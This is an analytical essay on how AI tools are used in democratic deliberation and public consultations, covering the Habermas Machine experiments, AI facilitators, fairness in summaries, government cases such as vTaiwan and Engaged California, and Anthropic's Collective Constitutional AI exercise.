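Polis can show where people agree, but it does not write a text for them to approve. Google DeepMind built a system for this and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. It works as follows:

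1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the leading drafts.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
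6. The system uses the criticisms to produce new drafts, and the members rank those.

In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were trained and promised a bonus, but they were not professionals. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

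After the criticism round, participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. People may favour a text that they have worked on, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms but the machine drafted some of the statements without using them. Groups still ranked the statements that used the criticisms above those that didn't.

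Agreement within groups also rose by about eight points, measured as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question. It did not rise in groups whose members read one another's opinions without a mediator. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves this measure by 40 points, so the average effect equals one such change in every five groups. Private mediation may matter more than AI here, because views converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won.

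The statements represented minority opinions fairly well. People in the minority made up 29% of divided groups on average, and a numerical comparison of the texts put the weight of their opinions at 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after criticism. But participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

Tessler and colleagues then recruited a representative sample of 200 people from the UK for an online assembly on nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from a minority of 39% to a majority of 51%. The researchers found no clear link between slanted statements and such shifts, although a test of this size could miss a modest one. Participants did not hear the expert evidence that a citizens' assembly normally hears, and the machine does not check facts.

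*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a more basic objection by the scholar Volpe. Volpe argues that Habermas sees some consensus as a precondition of good discussion, not its goal, so a machine that searches for agreement may get Habermas's theory backwards. Tessler and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that a group statement can record a range of views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement. An authority could still treat such an endorsement as support for a policy.

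The experiments used groups of up to five, far fewer people than a public consultation involves. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that one statement for a thousand people might be short and bland, and that nobody could easily check it. Their proposal, which still needs a trial, is to divide the thousand into 100 tables of ten and find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level. But a view held by one person at each table could be dropped at all 100 tables in the first stage, even though its 100 supporters would fill ten tables.

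### AI moderators in live discussions

Some AI tools join a live conversation, whereas participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never talked to one another. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two randomised trials in which groups of four or five people spent ten minutes discussing whether to use AI in healthcare. A bot broadened the discussion by introducing arguments that the group had not considered, even when it was labelled as AI. Such a bot could help participants who know little about a subject, but its designer has some control over which missing arguments it supplies.

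A later Google DeepMind experiment found that an AI moderator can please participants without helping them agree. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide money between charities after five minutes of text chat. The researchers shared out $7,200 according to the groups' choices. In the main study, each of 225 groups had one round with no facilitator, one with an AI that summarised the discussion, and one with an AI that looked for common failings, such as agreeing too soon.

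Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, but there was little room for improvement because the groups already agreed closely after talking. Participants still preferred having a facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts do not support this, since the balance between speakers hardly changed and the three people together sent an average of 14 messages instead of 15. In a smaller study that compared models, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 540 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote 116.

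The facilitators also changed how the money was divided. Compared with having no facilitator, the Global Fund for Women's share of the budget was 5.5 percentage points lower with the AI that looked for failings and 3.8 points lower with the AI that summarised. Parisi and colleagues suggest that the AI repeated unusual proposals, making them seem more legitimate. The analysis was unplanned and covered nine charities, but the reported result (p < 0.001) would still be significant after correcting for that many comparisons. The facilitators were small models from 2025, and newer ones may steer groups less, or more skilfully.

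Participants trusted the process more in the conditions where the AI influenced the result. An organiser could therefore gain legitimacy from using an AI facilitator without giving anyone more say.

### Minority views in AI summaries

Summarising requires the least from participants, who don't have to vote or approve a draft. A language model is prompted to condense their comments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions from people in the United States about ten questions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion and on its detail, neutrality and usefulness for policy. The researchers used these ratings to train a model that scored summaries against individual opinions on a scale from 0 to 1.

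The best model scored 0.62 overall and the worst 0.55. Scores improved as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, then levelled off. This is a concern for consultations with thousands of responses, although newer models may perform better.

For two of the questions, the researchers collected another 1,000 opinions on each and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariff policy but was only about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. When software picked out unusual opinions instead, it mostly identified different people, but the average gaps were still 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the small size of the minority groups does not explain the gaps.

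The scoring model is a weak point in this evidence. Its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. General-purpose language models did much worse, but the scorer may be less accurate at recognising unusual opinions. Some gap between common and unusual opinions is also reasonable, because a one-page summary cannot give a view with five supporters as much space as one with 500. Judging whether a summary is fair requires a rule for how much space each view deserves.

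*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a rule for a list of k statements that has to represent n people. Each person is paired with one statement, so that every statement stands for about n/k people. The list has "balanced justified representation" if there is no group S, statement α and level of approval θ for which:

- S contains at least n/k people
- everyone in S would rate α at θ or higher
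- everyone in S rates the statement paired with them below θ

The pilot condensed the opinions of 100 people into five statements, so n/k was 20. Suppose 40 of them would rate the same statement 8 out of 10. If 20 or more of the 40 ended up with statements they rated below 8, they would form a group that breaks the rule, so at most 19 can be worse off. By the same reasoning, the rule doesn't protect a minority of 19 people, and an organiser who wants to protect smaller groups has to allow more statements.

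Language models make it possible to apply this rule to statements nobody has written yet. The model predicts how much each person would like a new statement, and it writes statements to suit particular sets of people. The guarantee covers all possible statements, but only if the model's answers are accurate. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) extends the guarantee to approximately correct answers. The paper also explains why balance matters. If 90 people hold a view and 10 reject it, a list with one statement for each side would make the public look evenly split.

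*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) notes that even a balanced list may contain redundant statements, which wastes space when only a few can be shown. Still, in a randomised trial by Venkat (2024), which Gelauff cites, people felt better represented by a summary that used a method from social choice (the theory of how to combine preferences) than by one from Polis.

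### How the organiser's choices affect the result

A summary can include every comment and still leave the organiser free to decide what the top priority is. Suppose a council receives 100 comments about its high street, each with one request:

| Request | Comments |
| --- | --- |
| More trees | 30 |
| More parking for disabled drivers | 20 |
| More general parking | 20 |
| Ramps on the pavements | 15 |
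| Buses that wheelchair users can board | 15 |

The council could reasonably group these requests by the type of facility or by the purpose they serve, or it could leave them separate.

| Grouping | Top priority | Comments in support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By facility | Parking | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| By purpose | Access for disabled people | 20 + 15 + 15 = 50 |
| Each request separate | Trees | 30 |

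All three reports would be accurate, so an auditor who recounted the comments would find no mistake. But a council that wanted a car park could choose the first grouping and say residents had asked for one.

Language models also differ in how they group real comments. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food assistance benefits. All four distinguished support from opposition with average accuracy between 93% and 96%. But the average number of themes they found ranged from 137 for Mistral Medium to 237 for GPT-5.4.

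Najera and colleagues also tried five versions of the prompt. They measured the overlap between two lists of themes as the number of themes in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.13 when the same model used different prompts and 0.03 between different models. Some of the mismatch is in wording, since two models may give the same theme different names. But a test of whether a model can tell support from opposition would not reveal these differences, so an authority could run several models, publish the list it prefers and truthfully report that the model's accuracy on that test was above 90%.

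The instructions can also define consensus in surprising ways. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) includes a prompt for training a model to write a single "consensus view". The model must label each opinion as agreeing, disagreeing or unclear, and then follow the majority. If exactly half agree and fewer than half disagree, the prompt sets the result to "disagree". So if five people out of ten agreed, one disagreed and four were unclear, the consensus would be "disagree". A reader who saw only the final text would be misled about what people thought, although there is a case for requiring more than half to approve a change.

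Even a system that predicts everyone's preferences perfectly needs a rule for combining them. Suppose four people would rate draft A at 7 out of 7 and a fifth would rate it at 1, while all five would rate draft B at 5. Draft A has the higher average, 5.8 against 5, but draft B is better for the least satisfied person. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe an earlier version of their system that could use either standard. The organiser can also change the goal. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that a different prompt could make the Habermas Machine highlight disagreement instead of consensus.

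Organisers have influence before any analysis begins, because they word the question. In the 2025 study of 18 models, narrower questions tended to produce better summaries, so an organiser who wants a tidy report has a reason to ask them. In Polis, the organiser also decides which of the participants' statements others can vote on. In the conversations that Gelauff could classify, organisers rejected about 45% of submitted statements, and the software did not tell participants what had happened to theirs. Many of the rejected statements may have been duplicates or off topic. Those that had already received votes drew more passes than similar statements, but not clearly more disagreement, which suggests that at least some were unclear or irrelevant.

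### Public attitudes to AI-run participation

People are less willing to join a discussion if they hear that AI will help run it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025. Each respondent read about six tasks in a public discussion, such as summarising comments or translating. The researchers randomly attributed three of the tasks to AI and three to humans. Attributing a task to AI had modest effects, reducing willingness to take part by 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations) and the expected quality of the discussion by 0.29 points (about 0.22 standard deviations).

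Respondents disliked the use of AI for several tasks that researchers consider especially promising, including summarising content and combining opinions. They rated AI fact-checking about the same as human fact-checking. People who saw large benefits or few risks in AI marked it down only slightly or not at all.

This could skew who takes part. In a consultation about AI policy, for example, the people most worried about AI would be the most likely to stay away, so the results would be more favourable to AI than public opinion is. Better summaries would not correct this, because the people who stayed away would not have submitted anything to summarise.

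The Habermas Machine's users knew that an algorithm wrote its statements and still preferred them to the ones written by people. Experience with AI may make people more comfortable with it, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest. But these users had chosen to join an online study, and people who strongly object to AI may not sign up for one, so organisers who hope experience will win them over still have to persuade them to take part.

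### Safeguards and how well they work

A summary is easier to check if every claim comes with quotations. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this and applies it to 4,322 responses to a European Commission consultation on digital consumer protection. For each topic it finds in a response, the model must copy a passage word for word, and readers can click through to the original. Of the 20,951 quotations, 99.1% matched the source exactly or nearly exactly, and about 190 did not.

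The tool also found concerns outside the seven topics its designers had specified, such as age verification and the ownership of digital goods. But a matching quotation proves only that somebody wrote those words, not that the model put the passage under the right topic or noticed every important point. In the high-street example, all three reports could quote real residents throughout.

Asking participants to approve or correct a summary deals with some of these problems, since people can object when it leaves out their view. The Habermas Machine's criticism round is the best test of this so far, and it improved the statements and gave minority opinions more weight. But the whole procedure, from first opinions to final vote, took about 15 minutes per question in groups of five, and in a consultation with thousands of participants, probably only some would respond. Tessler, Evans and colleagues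 suggest showing people the system's predictions about their preferences so they can correct mistakes. This would be particularly useful for people whose preferences the model predicts poorly because of how they write, such as speakers of non-standard English.

Najera and colleagues propose running several models and sending a human the comments on which the models disagree. They tried a version of this with 40 comments and one human annotator. After seeing the models' labels, the annotator often gave an interpretation that no model had produced. Giving the models a fixed list of 17 categories made most of the deep disagreement disappear, but Najera and colleagues argue that the list only hid it. Agreement between models is therefore not enough to show that a summary is right.

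*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a platform for live discussions on which AI flags potentially abusive messages and a human supervisor decides what to do. Gelauff recommends that organisers decide in advance which statements to admit, document the policy and analyse the full set of votes again at the end. Publishing the prompt, the model and the original comments as well would let outsiders try other groupings and see whether the top priority changes.

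These experiments measure whether people agree with a text, whether it is faithful to what they wrote and how many opinions a tool can handle, but almost never what an authority did next. Most end once the group has a statement or the model has produced a summary. In the charity experiment, the groups' choices determined real donations by a rule the researchers had fixed in advance, so no official had to decide whether to act on them. Better tools can give an authority a more accurate account of what the public wants, but these tests don't show whether it will act differently as a result.

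## AI-supported consultations run by governments

In a government consultation, unlike in most of these tests, an official has a decision to make after the AI finishes. The broadest survey of such uses is the 2026 study by the OECD and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. It covers 50 cases from 22 countries, sorted into nine types by the task the AI performs.

| Type of use | What the AI does | Example |
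| --- | --- | --- |
| Sense-making | Groups and summarises comments | Residents' comments on design rules for part of Cambridge, England |
| Virtual assistance | Answers questions through a chatbot | Madrid's assistant Clara, which explains how to take part |
| Translation | Lets people take part in their own language | An EU conference in 24 languages |
| Transcription | Turns speech into text | About 2,500 statements on self-driving vehicles in Lugano, Switzerland |
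| Facilitation | Shares out speaking time or looks for common ground | 514 Chileans discussing pensions and health care |
| Moderation | Filters out spam and abuse | The social media accounts of a Slovak president |
| Simulation | Pictures possible futures | New uses for three streets in Helsinki |
| Information development | Drafts texts or adapts them | Easy-to-read versions of council documents in Swindon, England |
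| Participation architecture | Structures a whole online discussion | More than 18,000 Finns voting on statements in Polis |

Sense-making was the most common type, with 15 cases, followed by virtual assistance with 9 and translation with 8, according to a policy brief on the study by the OECD and the foundation. The other six types had between two and four cases each. The researchers found the cases through desk research and warn that the sample may not represent AI use in general. Governments also probably publicise their successes more than their failures.

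The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, the chapter that sets out the nine types, also classifies tools by whether they serve the public or the administration, and by the problems they might ease, such as cost or poor access. It contains very little about decisions and has no category for what the authority did afterwards. Most of the case descriptions give the number of participants or the time saved. The Cambridge case comes closest to describing a decision, because the city used residents' first comments to draft five design principles and then asked for comments on the draft. However, the account does not show whether planners would have written different principles without those first comments. In Helsinki, residents and local businesses discussed what to do with the three streets, but the summer closure to cars seems to have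 been settled already.

The 50 consultations may still have influenced decisions, because the study set out to map uses of AI, not to measure their effects. But the OECD reports that researchers agree AI cannot fix the disconnection between participation and decision-making. In its 2023 survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation, a lower share than in 2021. Finding out whether such low expectations are justified requires following individual consultations from the question to the decision.

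### vTaiwan and the rules for Uber

The most famous of these consultations is vTaiwan, which combines public meetings with online tools such as Polis. In December 2014 Jaclyn Tsai, a Taiwanese minister, asked volunteers at a hackathon to build a platform where the whole country could discuss policy, according to Participedia. The volunteers, who belonged to a community of programmers and activists called g0v, created vTaiwan in response.

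*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) describes how three ministries asked vTaiwan in 2015 to consider how to regulate Uber, which had entered Taiwan in 2013. More than 4,000 people took part in a four-week Polis survey, which set the agenda for a consultation meeting. Participants agreed, among other things, that the minimum fare should not fall and that drivers should pick up only passengers who had booked through the app. Uber accepted the points of agreement, and the government pledged to put them into a new regulation. The pledge was political, since the process itself allowed the responsible agency to adopt or reject the results.

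The government was already acting against Uber. It had fined the company about $1 million by 2015 and was considering whether to revoke its licence, according to Fortune's *Uber Will Suspend Service in Taiwan* (2017). What happened after the consultation also owed a lot to fines and lobbying:

- In December 2016 the legislature sharply raised the fines for unlicensed ride-sharing, as Fortune's *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan* (2016) reported.
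- In February 2017 Uber suspended its service, by which time its fines exceeded $10 million. It returned two months later after talks with the authorities, according to Toh (2017), in *Uber Is Back in Taiwan After a Two-Month Suspension*, and now worked through car rental firms.
- In 2019 the transport ministry gave in to pressure from the taxi industry and wrote an "Uber clause" that separated rental cars from taxis, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Uber Stays in Taiwan, But at a Price* (2020).
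- Uber then moved to the government's Multi Purpose Taxi scheme, in which it supplies technology to taxi fleets.

Taiwan would almost certainly have regulated Uber without vTaiwan, so any influence participants had was over the terms. The final arrangement, in which the app sends licensed taxis to passengers, fits what they agreed on fairly well. But the taxi industry wanted something similar and pressed for it for years, while the consultation lasted a few weeks. The main study of the case, *vTaiwan* by Hsiao, Lin and colleagues, doesn't settle whether the consultation shaped the terms. It presents the case as an example of open, crowdsourced lawmaking, but its co-authors include Audrey Tang, who led the consultation and later became digital minister.

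### The claim that 80% of vTaiwan's cases led to action

Supporters of digital democracy often say that 80% of vTaiwan's cases led to government action. Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, a prominent source for the claim, says that vTaiwan held detailed deliberations on 28 issues, 80% of which led to "legislative action", and had about 200,000 users at its peak. The chapter is from a book that Tang co-wrote, so the figure comes from people close to the project. Noveck, in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, credits participants with helping to craft 26 pieces of national legislation, but 80% of 28 issues is only about 22. Both counts could be right if some issues led to more than one law, but either is hard to check without a list that links each issue to a law.

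Even an accurate 80% would not measure participants' influence. "Legislative action" could mean a law that follows their advice, a law that contradicts it or a bill that never passes. Ministries also helped choose the issues, and they are most likely to request consultations on subjects they already have to legislate on. The rate could therefore be high even if the comments had no effect.

Decide Madrid let residents propose whatever they liked, and they submitted 28,000 proposals from 2015 onwards. Noveck reports that only one became policy. This rate is not directly comparable with the 80% rate for issues chosen by a ministry, because those issues start with official backing and most individual proposals never attract much support. Still, the difference probably has far more to do with who chooses the subject than with the quality of the software.

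vTaiwan later declined. Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped to create it, said that nobody had used it for a major decision since 2018. He blamed the lack of any obligation to adopt its recommendations, which meant that legislators "don't take it seriously". A draft of Tang's book gave similar reasons, according to an archived chat among vTaiwan volunteers at g0v (2024). It mentioned the effort each case took, the narrow range of subjects and the absence of any mandate for the government to respond. One volunteer was surprised by the passage and asked whether the group should help to revise it.

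Hsu's explanation is plausible but incomplete, because vTaiwan was just as advisory in 2015, when three ministries used it. Fewer people in power seem to have wanted to use it later, and because the government had no duty to respond, nothing kept the process going once their interest faded. Online participation in Taiwan continued on Join, a government platform on which residents can start petitions. More than half of the population has used Join, according to the Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis. Ministries have to answer petitions that collect 5,000 signatures.

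### California's plan after the Los Angeles fires

California has published more than most governments about what it did with residents' views. Its programme, Engaged California, started with a pilot on recovery from the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. The state set the subject, and residents submitted 1,289 comments on what recovery should involve. Experts and community leaders used generative AI to turn these into 19 policy options, on which residents voted and commented online. According to Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans*, the organisers invited more than 3,000 people to take part over six months.

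Far fewer people than that voted on a typical option. Residents cast 3,977 votes on the 19 options, an average of 209 per option. Survivors of the two main fires, Eaton and Palisades, ranked the same needs highest, which makes the result more credible. But the voters chose to take part, so high support among them does not establish what all survivors wanted.

No law required anyone to act on the result, but Engaged California's *What we heard* promised that the organisers would work with officials "to find actions that respond to the deliberation" and would publish those actions. The state kept this promise for the five most popular options, which became its action plan.

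| What residents asked for | Average support | What the state lists as a response | Other causes and gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bury power lines and make equipment safer | 92% | Planning with utility companies and an executive order to speed up the work | The governor signed the order in March 2025, months before the plan |
| Improve the water supply for firefighting | 87% | Full storage tanks, backup pumps and a change to the county fire code | The code change brings the county into line with state requirements |
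| Build communication networks that work when phone towers fail | 86% | An outside review of emergency alerts, more training and clearer messages | The response is mostly about alerts, not new networks |
| Create a single directory of financial help | 82% | $3 billion in federal aid and loans, and mortgage relief | Money, but no directory |
| Set up dedicated teams to help with building permits | 82% | One-stop centres that had helped more than 12,500 people, and faster reviews | A close match, but the state gives no opening date for the centres |

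A promise to "find" actions is easy to keep when several governments are already responding to a disaster. The alert reforms had a strong cause apart from the consultation. The fires killed 31 people, and Los Angeles County adopted every recommendation of an independent review, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *LA County Adopts Fire Response Reforms After Deadly January Blazes*. A separate commission of 20 experts and community leaders had also given the county a list of 59 recovery actions in June 2025. Much of the response might have been the same if an official had read only that list and the review.

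For the March executive order, this is evidence against influence, because the governor could not have been following a vote that residents had not yet held. He might have seen some of their early comments, but that would be a weak basis for crediting them. For the permit centres and the water system, the evidence is missing. The best candidate for influence is the county's recovery fund, which is not in the table. The state says that renters asked officials not to leave them out, and that the fund now includes direct rental assistance. A record of what the fund covered before the renters spoke up would show whether they changed it.

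The other fourteen options, which included denser housing, got no individual response. The governor's office has since said the pilot produced 19 recommendations for government action, but these were options that experts and an AI had drafted for the vote. The residents ended up with a five-part plan, so calling all 19 options recommendations makes their programme sound larger than it was.

The California Office of Data and Innovation's *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild* calls the result "an action plan they helped create". That describes the document fairly, but the actions under each heading mostly came from agencies, utilities and elected officials.

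### California's consultation on AI

In May 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom opened Engaged California to every resident of the state for a consultation on AI. The report came out on 13 October. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), which is based on an announcement from the governor's office, lists the three requests to the state with the most support: hold AI companies accountable for harm, protect people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and set rules for where and how people can use AI safely. One participant wanted more transparency about data centres, and another wanted companies to test models for bias before release.

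According to the announcement, the recommendations "will help guide policy decisions", which does not commit the governor to any particular action. The announcement also describes the recommendations as adding to Newsom's existing policy framework. Among the laws it lists in that framework is SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to be open about safety. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, eight months before the statewide consultation began, so participants cannot have influenced it.

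It is too early to look for effects on later laws. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, less than three months after the report, so most of the decisions it could guide will fall to his successor and the legislature. The three themes are also broad enough to match almost any AI bill, so a match would be weak evidence of influence. There would be a reasonable case for influence if the legislature passed a specific proposal that came from participants and appeared in no bill before May 2026, and if the legislators who introduced the bill cited the report.

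### Bowling Green and Brazil

The local government around Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents a much more open question in early 2025 about what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years. About 8,000 people took part in a month-long Polis conversation and cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 ideas. Jigsaw, a technology incubator at Google, supplied an AI tool that grouped and summarised the results.

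This is a high turnout for a local consultation, but it also limits what the votes can show. The average participant voted on about 125 ideas, or 3% of the list. An open question gives residents more control over the agenda than Californians had over their 19 options, but a list of 4,000 ideas also makes it easy for officials to choose the ones that suit them. The county did not have to answer each idea, and it could truthfully say that residents had asked for almost any later project. To find out whether residents changed any decisions, somebody would have to compare the county's budgets and plans from before the conversation with the projects it approved afterwards.

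About 1.4 million people took part in 2023 when Brazil's government used its federal platform, Brasil Participativo, to consult on its plan for 2024–27. They could vote on programmes that ministries had drafted or add their own proposals, and the result was advisory. The OECD describes a modest use of AI on the platform, an avatar that translates the website into sign language. This may help deaf people take part, but it does not affect how officials treat their contributions. The lower house of Brazil's Congress uses a set of AI tools called Ulysses, one of which analyses citizens' feedback. The OECD does not link either the avatar or Ulysses to a decision.

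The Good Lobby's *How is AI enabling citizen participation in government* (2026) cites Brazil as proof that governments can make large-scale participation work. Most of the experience it cites predates current AI tools, so Brazil's results are evidence about participation rather than AI. Brazil's national conferences, for instance, involved millions of people before these tools existed, and their effect on the law is debatable.

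Better evidence comes from São Paulo, although the city does not yet use AI for this purpose. *Exploring AI Capabilities in Participatory Budgeting within Smart Cities* (Sousa, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes its yearly Citizen Budget. A 2025 decree sets aside R$10 million for each of 32 districts, but the city may still refuse what residents choose. Since 2025, elected residents' councils have been able to appeal when officials judge a proposal unfeasible. They filed 217 appeals that year, and officials revised their decision in 18% of them (about 39).

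Those 39 come close to measuring influence directly. The officials had already refused in writing, so there is a record of what they would have done without the appeal, which nearly every other case lacks. Some officials might have spotted their own mistakes later, and a revised assessment only lets a proposal go forward to a non-binding vote. The benefits were also uneven, since 73% of the appeals came from districts with better organised councils. Still, a right to challenge a refusal appears to be able to change decisions even in an advisory process.

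In São Paulo, only seven civil servants handled the appeals, and they did not have time to examine them all thoroughly. Sousa and colleagues propose using AI for tasks such as grouping similar demands. If that gave the civil servants more time for each appeal, residents might win more of them.

### Consult and the case for faster analysis

The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year. Analysing one with 30,000 responses typically takes 25 analysts three months, according to the OECD. An AI team inside the government built a tool called Consult to do part of this work. It finds themes in the responses, sorts the responses by theme and displays the results on a dashboard.

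In 2025 the team tested Consult on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The tool identified themes well, sped up the review and helped reduce reviewers' bias. It was less good at noticing themes missing from its list, and analysts wanted more control over some steps. A missing theme is a serious error because a concern that isn't on the list may never reach the minister, whereas a comment filed under the wrong theme is still counted.

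The OECD estimates that using Consult for every consultation would save £20 million and 75,000 hours a year. That works out to £267 per hour of analysis, which is far too much for a civil servant's time. If the unit is really days, £267 a day is much more likely, and the average consultation would save about 125 working days.

British courts expect a public body that consults people to consider the responses conscientiously before it decides, but the body doesn't have to agree with them or answer each one. The Scottish test compared ways of analysing responses, so it doesn't show whether ministers decided anything differently.

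Officials still have a good argument for such tools, because faster analysis could let them use comments they once could not read. When thousands of responses arrive shortly before a deadline, officials may only skim them or read a sample, and a response that nobody reads has no influence. Cambridge's consultation team estimated that its AI tool halved the time needed to analyse written comments.

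As a hypothetical example, suppose one resident has noticed a real flaw in a plan, officials have time to read a fifth of the responses, and there is a 10% chance that they will change the plan if they read hers. Her chance of changing it is then 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. A tool that reliably brought her comment to their attention would raise this to 10%. But if the minister has already decided, the resident's comment has no chance of changing the plan, however many responses officials read.

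The argument is thus strongest for large consultations on undecided questions, particularly technical ones where a single comment can expose a mistake. It also depends on the tool finding unusual comments, which is where Consult was weakest in the Scottish test. A government could instead use the time it saves to employ fewer analysts or hold more consultations. The OECD warns that too many overlapping consultations already tire people out and reduce participation.

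### Unanswered consultations on AI policy

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined how the United States, Colombia and Australia asked for public comments on AI policy and what they did with them. Few people responded to any of these three recent consultations, so lack of time to read the responses cannot explain what happened. The British figures suggest that an analyst can process about 19 responses a day, and the last column of this table applies that rate to each country.

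| | Period for comments | Responses | Largest group of respondents | Days for one analyst to read them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 326 | Individuals (74%) | 17 |
| Colombia | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 73 | Academics (58%) | 4 |
| Australia | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 510 | Individuals (36% of published responses) | 27 |

In each country, the government set the questions. The US telecommunications agency, the NTIA, asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions about AI models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are publicly available. Most respondents answered only a few. Colombia's science ministry asked for views on a draft plan for the ethical use of AI, but it did not attach the draft to its announcement, and one respondent had trouble finding it. Australia asked about safe and responsible AI, and held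 roundtables and an online town hall.

The three governments then gave very different accounts of what they had done with the comments. An NTIA official said the agency had "listened to concerns", without saying which. In its final report, the agency mentioned that it had asked for comments but did not show how they had affected the report. US courts expect agencies making binding rules to answer significant comments, but that duty did not apply to the NTIA because it was writing a report for the White House.

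Colombia published its final plan six days after comments closed. The government said the public had "improved" it, and the ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical team had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated the relevant ones. But the two researchers found that the final plan kept the structure and content of the draft and did not mark any changes.

Australia took five months to reply and was much more specific. Its interim response linked public concerns to planned measures, some of which can be traced to individual submissions. For example, several respondents had called for specialised oversight, and the government set up a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards for AI.

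Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was really responsive. That seems too harsh on Australia, given what they found there, and it treats a lack of evidence of influence as a lack of influence. In the American case, commenters could have had a lot of influence or none. The NTIA published no draft before it asked for comments, so there is nothing to compare the final report with. The report advised against immediate restrictions on open models, as many commenters wanted, but the agency might have advised this anyway.

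In the Colombian case, there is evidence that the 73 people who responded in January and February had little influence. The final version was largely the same as the draft that existed before the consultation. The six-day gap was also short for revising a national plan, although one analyst could have read every response in four days. The ministry may have made small improvements that it did not point out, and the draft may already have reflected the views of academics and companies consulted during its preparation.

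Aaronson and Moreno expect governments that do not respond to comments to lose public trust. They did not measure trust before and after, so this is a prediction, though the survey experiments from Ireland and Flanders suggest that the loss depends on how many people notice. The lack of a response affects commenters more immediately. An American who wrote to the NTIA cannot tell whether her argument was accepted, rejected or never read, so she has little information to help her decide whether to write again or how to make a better case.

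Governments could remove much of this uncertainty with little effort by publishing a draft before they ask for comments, then publishing the final version with every change marked alongside the comment that prompted it. Language models could do much of the work of matching comments to changes, provided that an official confirmed the reason for each change. Without that check, a model could just as easily produce plausible links between comments and decisions the government had made before anyone commented.

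## Public input into AI companies' rules for their models

An AI company that asks the public how its model should behave can change the model without asking anyone else. After a government consultation, by contrast, a change may still need a vote in the legislature, money from another budget or the cooperation of several agencies. The company's response is therefore a direct test of whether it wants to act on what it hears. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which make the AI assistants Claude, ChatGPT and Meta AI, have all run such exercises since 2023.

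A company can also train the same model twice, once on its own rules and once on the public's, and compare how the two versions behave. No government can make such a comparison. For the model's behaviour, this provides both of the situations that Dahl's measure compares. The company decides separately whether to offer the public's version to its customers.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains Claude partly with a method called Constitutional AI, in which a grader model judges which of two responses is better using a list of principles written by the company, the constitution. Those judgements then help to train Claude. Since the principles are in ordinary language, people outside the company can write them too. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that develops ways for the public to shape AI, asked 1,002 US adults to do so. The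 sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but included only people who had read about or discussed generative AI.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how the answers became training rules:

1. Participants voted on statements in Polis, the opinion-mapping software, and could add their own after 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each.
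2. CIP removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive or off topic, which left 275.
3. Polis divided the voters into two groups. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other, and kept statements that scored above about 0.72.
4. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

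*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority", but step 3 gives the smaller group something close to a veto. For example, a statement could have the support of 95% of the larger group, which had about two-thirds of the voters, and 60% of the smaller group. Its overall support would be 83%, but it would fail because its score would be 0.95 × 0.60, or 0.57. The objection about majority rule is stronger for minorities that Polis does not identify as a group.

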